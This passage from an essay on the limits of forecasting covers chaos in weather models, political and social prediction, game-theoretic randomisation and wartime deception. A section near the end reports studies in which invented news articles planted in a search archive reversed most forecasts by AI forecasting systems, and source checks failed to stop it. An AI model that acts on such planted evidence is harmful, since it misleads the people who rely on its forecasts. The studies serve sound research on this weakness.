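*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that this apparent fault helps to explain why AI forecasts are so good. The records used for training leave out the smallest and fastest movements of air. A model can learn their average effect on large weather patterns without following each movement, so it avoids their rapidly growing errors. One version of Pangu-Weather moves forward 24 hours at a time and gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In another version,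 which moves forward one hour at a time, small errors grow in a way much closer to what Lorenz expected, and forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days.

The hourly version also takes 24 times as many steps, each of which can add a new mistake, and this may account for some of the difference. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same pattern in a much simpler artificial system, where forecasts from models trained on complete data were about seven times worse than those from models trained only on the large, slow movements.

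The two-week limit is therefore less certain than it once seemed, but nobody has beaten it by a wide margin with forecasts of daily weather made in advance. Some averages are easier to predict. Forecasters can often say months ahead whether the tropical Pacific will be unusually warm, though not whether it will rain on a given day.

### The forecast for D-Day

In June 1944, a weather forecast about a day and a half ahead mattered greatly to the Allies, who planned to land in Normandy on 5 June. They needed a low tide soon after dawn and some moonlight the night before. If they missed 5 to 7 June, they would have to wait about two weeks for another suitable tide.

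James Stagg, the chief meteorological adviser to the Allied commander, Dwight Eisenhower, described in his memoir *Forecast for Overlord* how the date of the Normandy landing was decided. His forecasters disagreed about 5 June. An American team compared the weather map with similar maps from past years and thought conditions would be good enough, while British teams expected a storm. Reports from Blacksod, on the west coast of Ireland, showed the pressure falling quickly, and early on 4 June Eisenhower postponed the landing by a day. That evening Stagg told him that a short break in the bad weather would probably arrive in time for 6 June. Eisenhower confirmed the new date early the next morning.

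Weather in the English Channel usually comes from the west, where the Allies had ships, aircraft and land stations. The Germans had far fewer observations from the Atlantic. Their commanders thought the weather made a landing unlikely, and Erwin Rommel, who commanded the defence of the coast, had gone home to Germany for his wife's birthday.

The forecast mattered because the Allies already had an invasion force waiting in port. The Allies were also lucky. The sea was still rough on 6 June, and the break in the weather could easily have been shorter. When the next suitable tides came, one of the worst June storms in decades hit the Channel and wrecked an artificial harbour that the Allies had built off Normandy. Eisenhower didn't know about that storm when he decided not to wait.

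### How political forecasts fade

Political forecasts also become less accurate the further ahead they are made, though researchers have measured this decline much less precisely. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner wrote that the experts' accuracy declined towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

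Over shorter periods, skill makes a clear difference. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites the same book's finding that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than the Good Judgment Project's other forecasters looking 100 days ahead. Better judgement therefore let them forecast at least 200 days further ahead with the same accuracy. This gain is much bigger than any in the storm example, but we can't assume it holds over ten years, because most of the project's questions had an answer within twelve months.

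The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded from Tetlock's earlier work that long-term political forecasting is impossible. To illustrate how tiny differences could change history, they asked what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Long-range forecasters also have little chance to learn from their mistakes. A meteorologist can check a forecast the next day, while someone who forecasts ten years ahead gets perhaps four results in a career. Poor long-range forecasts could therefore come from lack of practice as well as from chaos, and more practice would not remove the errors caused by chaos.

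How quickly accuracy declines also depends on the subject. In a 2023 paper on slow-moving changes in world politics, Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. A state planning decades ahead would do better to rely on forecasts of things that change slowly, such as a rival's population size, than on forecasts of who will govern that rival.

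### When rich data predict poorly

In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues tested whether social forecasts are poor only because forecasters have too little information. They used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since a child's birth. They gave 160 research teams thousands of facts about each family up to the child's ninth year and asked the teams to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

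The best models accounted for about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% for the other four outcomes. Accounting for 20% of the variation reduces the typical error by only about 11% compared with guessing the average for everyone. The data were detailed but covered few families by the standards of machine learning, so a much larger study might do better. In this one, however, a simple model with four pieces of information did almost as well as the best entries.

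An earlier experiment came closer to what meteorologists do when they run one forecast many times. In 2006, Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts set up a music website where about 14,000 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the songs. The researchers put the others at random into eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often people in their world had downloaded each song.

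All eight worlds began with the same songs and no downloads, but different songs became hits. One song came first in one world and fortieth in another. The songs judged best by visitors who saw no download counts rarely did very badly, and those judged worst rarely did very well. Most of the others could end up almost anywhere. So even someone who knew exactly how good each song was could not have predicted the charts well.

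Researchers had far more data on Twitter posts but still couldn't reliably predict which would succeed. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Travis Martin and colleagues, including Watts, tried to predict how widely posts would spread. They had detailed data on the posts and their writers, including how earlier posts had done, but their best models explained less than half of the variation in spread.

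### Is society like the weather?

These studies measure unpredictability in society, but none of them measures how fast errors grow. Meteorologists can measure this by starting two simulations almost identically and tracking how fast they diverge, but nobody can run the same test on a real country. The music experiment compared separate worlds, but they contained different people from the start, so it doesn't show that a tiny difference between them would have grown exponentially.

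Whether social systems are chaotic matters because forecasts can fade with time for other reasons. Suppose the price of grain moves up or down at random by about 1 crown a day, and a forecast is useful until its typical error reaches 10 crowns. Independent errors add up by their squares, so the horizon in days is

T = (10² − δ₀²) / 1²

Arden's horizon is 99 days if its estimate of today's price is wrong by 1 crown. Making that estimate ten times as accurate adds only about one day, because nearly all the error comes from events that haven't happened yet. Better information about the present extends the horizon even less here than it does under chaos.

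Brenner argues that social and political forecasts will always be less accurate than weather forecasts because governments and companies respond to one another, whereas rain doesn't respond to people carrying umbrellas. He gives no measurements to support the comparison. Responses can make a forecast fail, as the coast road example showed, but they can also make people easier to predict, as Borland's guarantee of bank deposits did. Some political questions are also easy to forecast, such as whether a popular president will still be in office next week.

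### The argument against long-range plans

Barak and Edelman use the comparison with weather to argue that better thinking brings less advantage as plans extend further ahead. A sophisticated forecaster can beat a simple rule by a wide margin over a short period, but over a long enough period both do no better than the average, so extra intelligence doesn't help. They illustrate this with a graph they call a cartoon, and say they aren't claiming that society meets every formal requirement for chaos.

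Barak and Edelman distinguish between AI systems with short-term goals and systems that make their own plans spanning years. A short-term system might design a bridge, write a program or choose investments for next week, and people can judge each result on its merits. Barak and Edelman expect such systems to become extremely useful, so they think a long-term AI would have to compete with people who have short-term AI to help them. They compare a company that has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers to one run entirely by AI. If chaos makes elaborate long-term strategies unreliable, the AI-run company may gain very little from its better planning.

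Barak and Edelman cite Swedish army tests of cognitive ability as evidence that processing information is not the key to leadership. Chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average man, while doctors scored about 1.2 above but earned a third as much as the executives. They reason that otherwise companies would choose leaders from the top 0.1% of scorers.

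This is weak evidence about what a far more capable planner could do. Companies also want executives who are persuasive, experienced and willing to do the job, and few people have all these qualities as well as an exceptional test score. Ability may still matter at the top, since executives of larger companies scored higher in the same data, at about 0.4 standard deviations above average in the smallest group, 0.6 in the middle and 0.85 in the largest.

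A reader commenting on the essay disputes the division between short-term and long-term work, citing the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove it long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, so plans that take decades can succeed in science. But a mathematical problem doesn't change while people work on it, so the example is weak evidence about plans that depend on what rival governments will do.

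### Winning without seeing far ahead

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* argues that even if prediction has a limit, people may not be close to it. The history of weather forecasting supports this. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, one estimate held that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data. AI models now do it well with about 40 years of data. Researchers still disagree about how much of the error in predicting world events is irreducible, and those who think the limit is near could be making a similar mistake. Even so, the extra day of hurricane warning from AI, which was a big advance for meteorologists, is far less than a ten-year plan would need.

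Arden might not need to forecast that far ahead, because many small wins can add up, as they did for the gambler who bet on a long series of events. Suppose Arden and Borland compete every week for a contract of the same value, and better one-week forecasts give Arden a 54% chance of winning each one. After ten weeks, Arden has a 48% chance of being ahead, 24% of being level and 28% of being behind. After 500 weeks, its chance of being ahead is about 96%, even though it never forecasts more than a week into the future.

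This is a good answer to the claim that power requires elaborate long-range plans, but it doesn't refute Barak and Edelman's main argument. They expect people to have excellent short-term AI too. If Borland buys a system whose one-week forecasts are as good as Arden's, each side wins half the contracts.

Arden could also correct its course as it went along. Suppose a gap of 1 million crowns opens in its budget and doubles every two months if nobody deals with it. After 30 months the gap would be almost 33 billion crowns, and a small mistake in measuring it at the start would make any forecast of the final figure useless. But if the treasury checks every month and can always bring the gap back down to 1 million, it never grows beyond about 1.4 million. To do this, the treasury only needs to know where the budget stands now and roughly what will happen next month.

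Barak and Edelman give the example of a long-term strategy that pays off only if a company keeps following it, like a chess sacrifice that makes sense only many moves later. Chaos is a serious problem for a plan like that, but much less of a problem for a government that builds up money, allies and skilled people, which would be useful in many possible futures, and decides later how to use them.

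But correcting course takes resources as well as forecasts. Arden's treasury needs the money to close the gap each month, and when Arden is competing with Borland, Borland can counter its corrections. A strong state can also make some events predictable instead of trying to predict them, as Borland did with its deposit guarantee, but only if people trust the state to pay.

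## How opponents make themselves hard to predict

Chaos makes some events hard to predict. Opponents can also make themselves hard to predict on purpose, most simply by choosing at random, as Borland's raiders did with the two mountain passes.

### The two-harbour game

Suppose Borland can raid one of two Arden harbours each month. A successful raid brings in 3 million crowns at the richer harbour and 1 million at the poorer one. Arden has a single warship, and a raid on the harbour it guards brings in nothing. If Arden can always predict Borland's choice, Borland never gets anything.

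If Borland instead attacks the richer harbour with probability 1/4, it averages 0.75 million whatever Arden does. It takes 1 million three-quarters of the time if the warship is at the richer harbour, and 3 million a quarter of the time if the warship is at the poorer one. Borland could announce these odds without losing anything, but any other odds would leave it worse off if Arden knew them.

| Chance that Borland attacks the richer harbour | Borland's average if Arden knows the odds (millions) |
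|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 25% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 |

Let q be the chance that Borland attacks the richer harbour and r the chance that Arden guards it. Borland's average is then

V(q, r) = 3q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r

The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of choices,

max over q of min over r of V = min over r of max over q of V

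This is the *minimax theorem*. The left side is the highest average Borland can guarantee when Arden knows Borland's odds. The right side is the lowest average Arden can hold Borland to when Borland knows Arden's odds. Here both are 0.75, and Arden holds Borland to that average by guarding the richer harbour three months in four. As with the passes, knowing Borland's odds doesn't help Arden if Borland has chosen the best ones. But if Borland tosses a fair coin instead, Arden can cut Borland's average to 0.5 by always guarding the richer harbour.

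A spy who foresees the draw itself would also help. Suppose the spy is right with probability a, which is at least one-half, and Borland knows this and picks its best odds in response. Borland's average is then

3(1 − a) / (3 − 2a)

A spy who is right 60% of the time reduces Borland's average from 0.75 to 0.67, and one who is right 90% of the time reduces it to 0.25.

### Penalty kicks and tennis serves

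Someone who randomises correctly should succeed equally often with every option, since otherwise they should use the better one more. Their past choices should also not help predict the next one. *Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) found that players met both conditions in 1,417 football penalties. *Game Plan* (2020) reproduced several of the main results with 12,399 more recent kicks.

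A kicker may choose a corner at random, but his movements can reveal the choice before he touches the ball. *Stop Guessing* (Bransen, Janssen and Davis, 2025) studied 7,872 penalties and distinguished goalkeepers who dive early from those who wait to read the kicker's movements. A typical goalkeeper who waits picks the correct corner about 59% of the time, but has less time to reach the ball. In the paper's simulation, such a goalkeeper saves 18.6% of on-target kicks during matches by diving late, compared with 17.0% if he dives early with the help of a statistical model.

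The model helped much less than watching the kicker. It used 47 facts about the kicker and the match but raised the typical probability given to the correct direction only from 37.9% to 38.5%. Against people who randomise this well, Arden would do better to look for signs of the current choice than to study past choices.

Evidence from tennis is mixed. *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) analysed nearly half a million serves. Men's win rates were very close to the theory's predictions, women's were somewhat less close, and better-ranked players came closer than others. But *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the elite players it studied served in the wrong proportions. Its test was more sensitive because it included serves aimed at the receiver's body and accounted for the score and previous serves.

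Anderson and colleagues estimate that Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by choosing better directions for his serves. In tennis, a small gain in points won produces a larger gain in games won. A server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins about 62% of games instead of 50%. But the estimate assumes that Djokovic would keep receiving the same way. Anderson and colleagues advise players against the strategy because receivers would eventually learn it.

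### People in the laboratory

Professionals may randomise well only in situations they have practised. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008), in *Experientia docet*, reported that professional footballers also played close to the equilibrium in a laboratory version of the penalty game. Levitt, List and Reiley (2009), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, found that students, bridge and poker professionals, and American professional soccer players did not play close to the equilibrium.

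Some of the poker players faced a computer that estimated their next move from their earlier ones. Levitt and colleagues warned them that it would exploit any departure from correct play, but they still played far from the equilibrium. No footballer mentioned, unprompted, that the card game reminded him of penalties. A government choosing a convoy route gets much less practice than a penalty taker, so it is probably more like these volunteers.

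Programs can exploit the habits that remain. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, beat people with models that predict a player's next move from the last few. But in *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* (2022), players facing an opponent they couldn't exploit were, as a group, fairly close to random in their play.

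People also have trouble finding patterns in other people's behavior. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) models an earlier experiment in which players failed to adapt to complex patterns in an opponent's moves. A machine might therefore detect a commander's habits that human analysts would miss.

The commander could remove these habits by rolling a die. Arden's forecasters would then have to find out the result before the raid, and they might have several hours to do so while Borland loaded its ships.

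An attacker can also add targets. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) gives a Cold War example. Suppose the Soviet Union will bomb either New York or Los Angeles, and American missile defences can protect only one, with a 75% chance of success. If the Soviet Union chooses at random, the defence works 37.5% of the time. With five possible cities, it works only 15% of the time.

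### Rational players who can't learn to predict each other

Arden may not be able to learn Borland's odds, however long it watches. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) proves that in some games, perfectly rational players can't all learn each other's odds by watching, whatever learning method they use.

In their example, two players each show heads or tails once a day. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. If the prize is always a dollar, each player should choose at random with equal odds, and each can correctly predict that the other will do so. But suppose the prizes are snacks, and neither player knows how much the other likes each one. B buys A an ice cream if both show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. A buys B a coke if A shows heads and B shows tails, and crisps if A shows tails and B shows heads.

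If A expects B to show tails, A will show tails. But if B predicts well, B will foresee this and show heads, so A's prediction will be wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them is randomising. A perfectly rational player randomises only when both options are worth exactly the same. If B thinks there is a 12.7% chance that A will show heads, B is indifferent only when

0.127 × u(buy ice cream) + 0.873 × u(eat crisps) = 0.127 × u(drink coke) + 0.873 × u(buy milkshake)

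Here u measures how much B likes or dislikes each result. B's tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range, so the chance that they satisfy this equation exactly is zero. B could have reached only finitely many predictions by any given day, so the chance that B is indifferent after any of them is also zero.

This simple argument assumes that the players care only about today. Foster and Young extended it to players who plan ahead. They say that a player learns to predict if

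(1/T) × Σ (pₜ − qₜ)² → 0 as T grows

where pₜ is the player's forecast for round t and qₜ is the probability the opponent actually uses. Their theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium requires both players to use all their options. It assumes that small random differences, drawn once at the start, make each player's payoffs uncertain to the other. The players know the range of these differences but learn about each other only from past moves. At least one of them then almost certainly never learns to predict.

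An earlier theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had seemed to suggest the opposite. They proved that rational players learn to predict each other if each initially gives some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is really using. Foster and Young point out that this condition may be very hard to meet. In the snack game, for instance, each player might assume that the other randomises with fixed odds, when in fact both choose heads on some days and tails on others without randomising.

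The theorem is only a limited obstacle to Arden. It allows Arden to predict Borland well while Borland fails to predict Arden. It doesn't cover a spy who reports Borland's true payoffs. It also assumes that players act on even the tiniest difference between two options, while a real player might treat them as equal and toss a coin. An outside observer may still find regular patterns in the players' average behaviour, even when they keep mispredicting each other's next move.

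### Doing the opposite of a prediction

Scriven described an agent who wants above all to prove the predictor wrong. He called this agent *contrapredictive* and defined the condition as

u > max ūᵢ − min ūᵢ

Here u is what the agent gains by doing something unpredicted, and ūᵢ is the value of option i when the predictor has foreseen it. Surprise has to matter more than the difference between the best and worst options. This condition holds for Borland in the harbour game, where a raid that Arden foresees gains nothing at either harbour. It apparently did not hold for Vladimir Putin in February 2022, since he invaded Ukraine even though the American president had publicly predicted that he would.

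Suppose the agent has all the predictor's information and can work out what it implies before choosing. If the information implied that the agent would go north, the agent would go south, so the information can't yield a correct prediction. With n options, a random choice would match the predictor's guess one time in n, so working out the prediction and avoiding it is worth u/n more than randomising.

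This agent can reproduce a secret prediction, so to defeat it the predictor must also keep some of its data or methods secret, or calculate faster than the agent can. Scriven advised a predictor with useful secret data to save it until the gain is very large, since using it would warn the agent. The Allies followed a similar principle when they protected Ultra. An actor with a large forecasting advantage may well have such data or methods, so Scriven's argument is most relevant to opponents who are nearly as good at forecasting.

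The philosopher Jenann Ismael studies a simpler case in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019). An engineer could easily build a box with a red light and a green light that takes a typed prediction of which light will flash, then flashes the other one.

The box seems to conflict with *determinism*, the view that the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew both and could therefore predict the whole future. If that intelligence had to type its prediction into the box, it would always be wrong, even though the box has only two lights.

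Ismael replies that determinism does not imply that such a predictor could exist inside the world. Only the complete state of the world fixes the future, and nobody inside the world can know that they have all of it. Something they haven't detected could always arrive and change the result. Under relativity, some of the events that determine what happens a second from now are so far away that no signal from them can have reached us yet.

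The prediction is also one of the causes of what the box does. To get it right, the predictor would have to adjust its prediction for the prediction's own effect, but the adjusted prediction would be wrong too. Similarly, no single forecast was right when Arden's response changed the chance that the strait would close. But an onlooker who saw someone type "green" could confidently predict that the box would flash red, because the box follows fixed rules. Anyone who keeps their prediction from the box can avoid the problem.

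### The Double Cross system and Operation Fortitude

An opponent can give the forecaster false evidence about its plans instead of hiding them. During the Second World War, the British security service MI5 controlled almost all of Germany's agents in Britain. Some had volunteered to work for the British, and others had agreed to after their capture. Under what was called the Double Cross system, the Twenty Committee supervised what these agents told Germany.

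Most of what MI5's double agents told Germany during the Second World War had to be true, or the Germans would have stopped trusting them. MI5 let them send facts that were harmless or would arrive too late to be useful. British codebreakers could read many of the messages German intelligence officers sent about these reports, so MI5 could see which stories the Germans believed and adjust the next ones. Reading these messages made Britain's deceptions much more effective.

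In 1944 the Allies used these agents in *Operation Fortitude* to mislead Germany about where they would invade. They feigned a threat to Norway and suggested that the main landing in France would come near Calais, where the Channel is narrowest. They invented an army group in south-east England, supposedly under General George Patton, and supported the story with false radio traffic and dummy landing craft.

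The most important agent was a Spaniard, Juan Pujol García, whom the British code-named Garbo. He had convinced the Germans that he ran a network of more than twenty informants, all of them imaginary. On 9 June, three days after the Allies landed in Normandy, he reported that the landings were a diversion and the main attack was still to come. Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks and awarded him the Iron Cross.

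It is hard to say how many of those troops stayed because of Fortitude. German commanders already thought Calais was the most likely target, and Allied bombing of railways and bridges made it difficult to move troops to Normandy. The deception probably worked as well as it did because it supported what the Germans already expected.

Better judgement would help a deceived forecaster only if it led them to doubt the source. Suppose Borland has a spy in Arden who reports which of two equally likely places Arden will attack. He is right 80% of the time if he is loyal and always wrong if Arden controls him. If c is the chance that Arden controls him, his report is right with probability

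0.8 × (1 − c)

This falls below 50% when c is above 37.5%. Borland would then do better to expect the opposite of what he reports. But if Arden realised Borland was doing this, it could have him tell the truth.

### Misleading AI forecasters

Most AI forecasting systems search the news before giving a probability, so false news can mislead them. Lu and Zhang (2026) tested this in *The Corroboration Illusion* with 500 questions whose answers were already known. They added invented articles to an archive of 17.4 million real ones and gave it to forecasters built on small, freely available models. In one test, a single invented article per question moved 56% of the forecasts it contradicted to the other side of 50%. About 12% crossed 50% between two runs of the same forecaster without false articles.

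With five invented articles per question, the best forecaster's Brier score worsened from 0.18 to 0.37, while always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. The forecasters were weak even without the invented articles, since 15% of the questions had the answer yes, and saying 15% every time would have scored 0.13. The forecasters also gave an article the same weight whether it appeared to come from a major news agency or an obscure website.

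More capable models are vulnerable too. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested five recent models from different companies. An invented article reversed 82% of the forecasts it contradicted on questions about shares, and 74% on questions from prediction markets. A real article in its place changed forecasts only about a third as often.

Zhang and Stadie also rebuilt two of the leading systems on ForecastBench from published descriptions. Searching widely normally helps these systems, but it also led them to the invented article in about 90% of runs on share questions, compared with 17% for a system that searched only once. On political questions, the article reversed 63% of opposing forecasts in one system and 74% in the other. On sports questions, it reversed only about a quarter.

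These tests may overstate the danger to the real systems. The rebuilt versions searched a fixed archive of a few thousand short passages, and an article from an unknown website might be harder to find on the open web. The companies may also have defences they haven't described. Neither study tested human forecasters, who might have believed some of the articles too.

Asking the models to check their sources didn't solve the problem. They flagged 98% of the invented passages as false, but also 46% of the real ones. The two strongest defences that Zhang and Stadie combined could stop small attacks but not larger ones. Even without an attack, these defences changed 29% of the system's decisions and discarded 39% of the real news it had found.

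The systems' average accuracy barely changed in these tests, because the attacker was guessing and often right by luck. A user who looked only at overall scores might not notice the attack. A government planting stories about its own plans would do more damage, because it would know which forecasts were false.

Real news can also mislead a model. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that models gave too much weight to recent headlines and sometimes changed a correct forecast to a wrong one. One model was asked about MATS, an academic programme, but the news it read was mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, so it answered about the show instead.

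Prediction markets may resist false information better, because traders who spot it can profit by betting against it. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) quotes Kalshi as saying that its prices barely reacted to a fake election poll that news outlets and campaigns had treated as real, though Kalshi has an obvious interest in saying so. A government that keeps its AI forecasts secret would have no outside traders to correct them, so it would need another way to check important evidence.

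### What unpredictability costs

Randomising protects Borland in the harbour game, but it means attacking the poorer harbour three months in four. If Arden had no forecasters and simply tossed a coin to place its warship, Borland could attack the richer harbour every month and average 1.5 million crowns. If Arden's forecasters can spot any pattern, Borland has to randomise and settle for 0.75 million. Arden's losses fall by half even though its forecasters never predict a single raid. (Arden could have achieved the same result without forecasters by guarding the richer harbour three months in four.)

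Unpredictability can also make ordinary work less efficient. Suppose Borland's supply convoys take 10 hours by the short road and 16 by the long one. If Borland picks the road by coin toss to avoid ambushes, the average journey takes 13 hours, 30% longer than by the short road. Borland also has to keep fuel and repair crews on both roads.

A leader who tries to be unpredictable may confuse allies and subordinates as much as the enemy. In October 1969 President Richard Nixon secretly raised the alert level of American nuclear forces, hoping that Soviet leaders would fear he might do something reckless and would press North Vietnam to make peace. Senior American commanders didn't know the reason for the orders. The Soviet Union did not help as Nixon had hoped, and the alert created a risk of misunderstanding on both sides.

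Promises are weaker when nobody can predict whether their maker will keep them. Suppose an ally that joins Borland in a battle would gain 20 if Borland's army turns up and lose 60 if it doesn't. The ally should join only if it thinks Borland is more than 75% likely to come. If Borland keeps its promises only 70% of the time, it will fight alone. Its threats will be weaker too, because an enemy has less reason to back down if Borland may not carry them out.

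Borland can reduce this drawback by being predictable about some things and not others. States with nuclear submarines hide the submarines' locations, but they want their enemies to be certain that a nuclear attack would bring retaliation.
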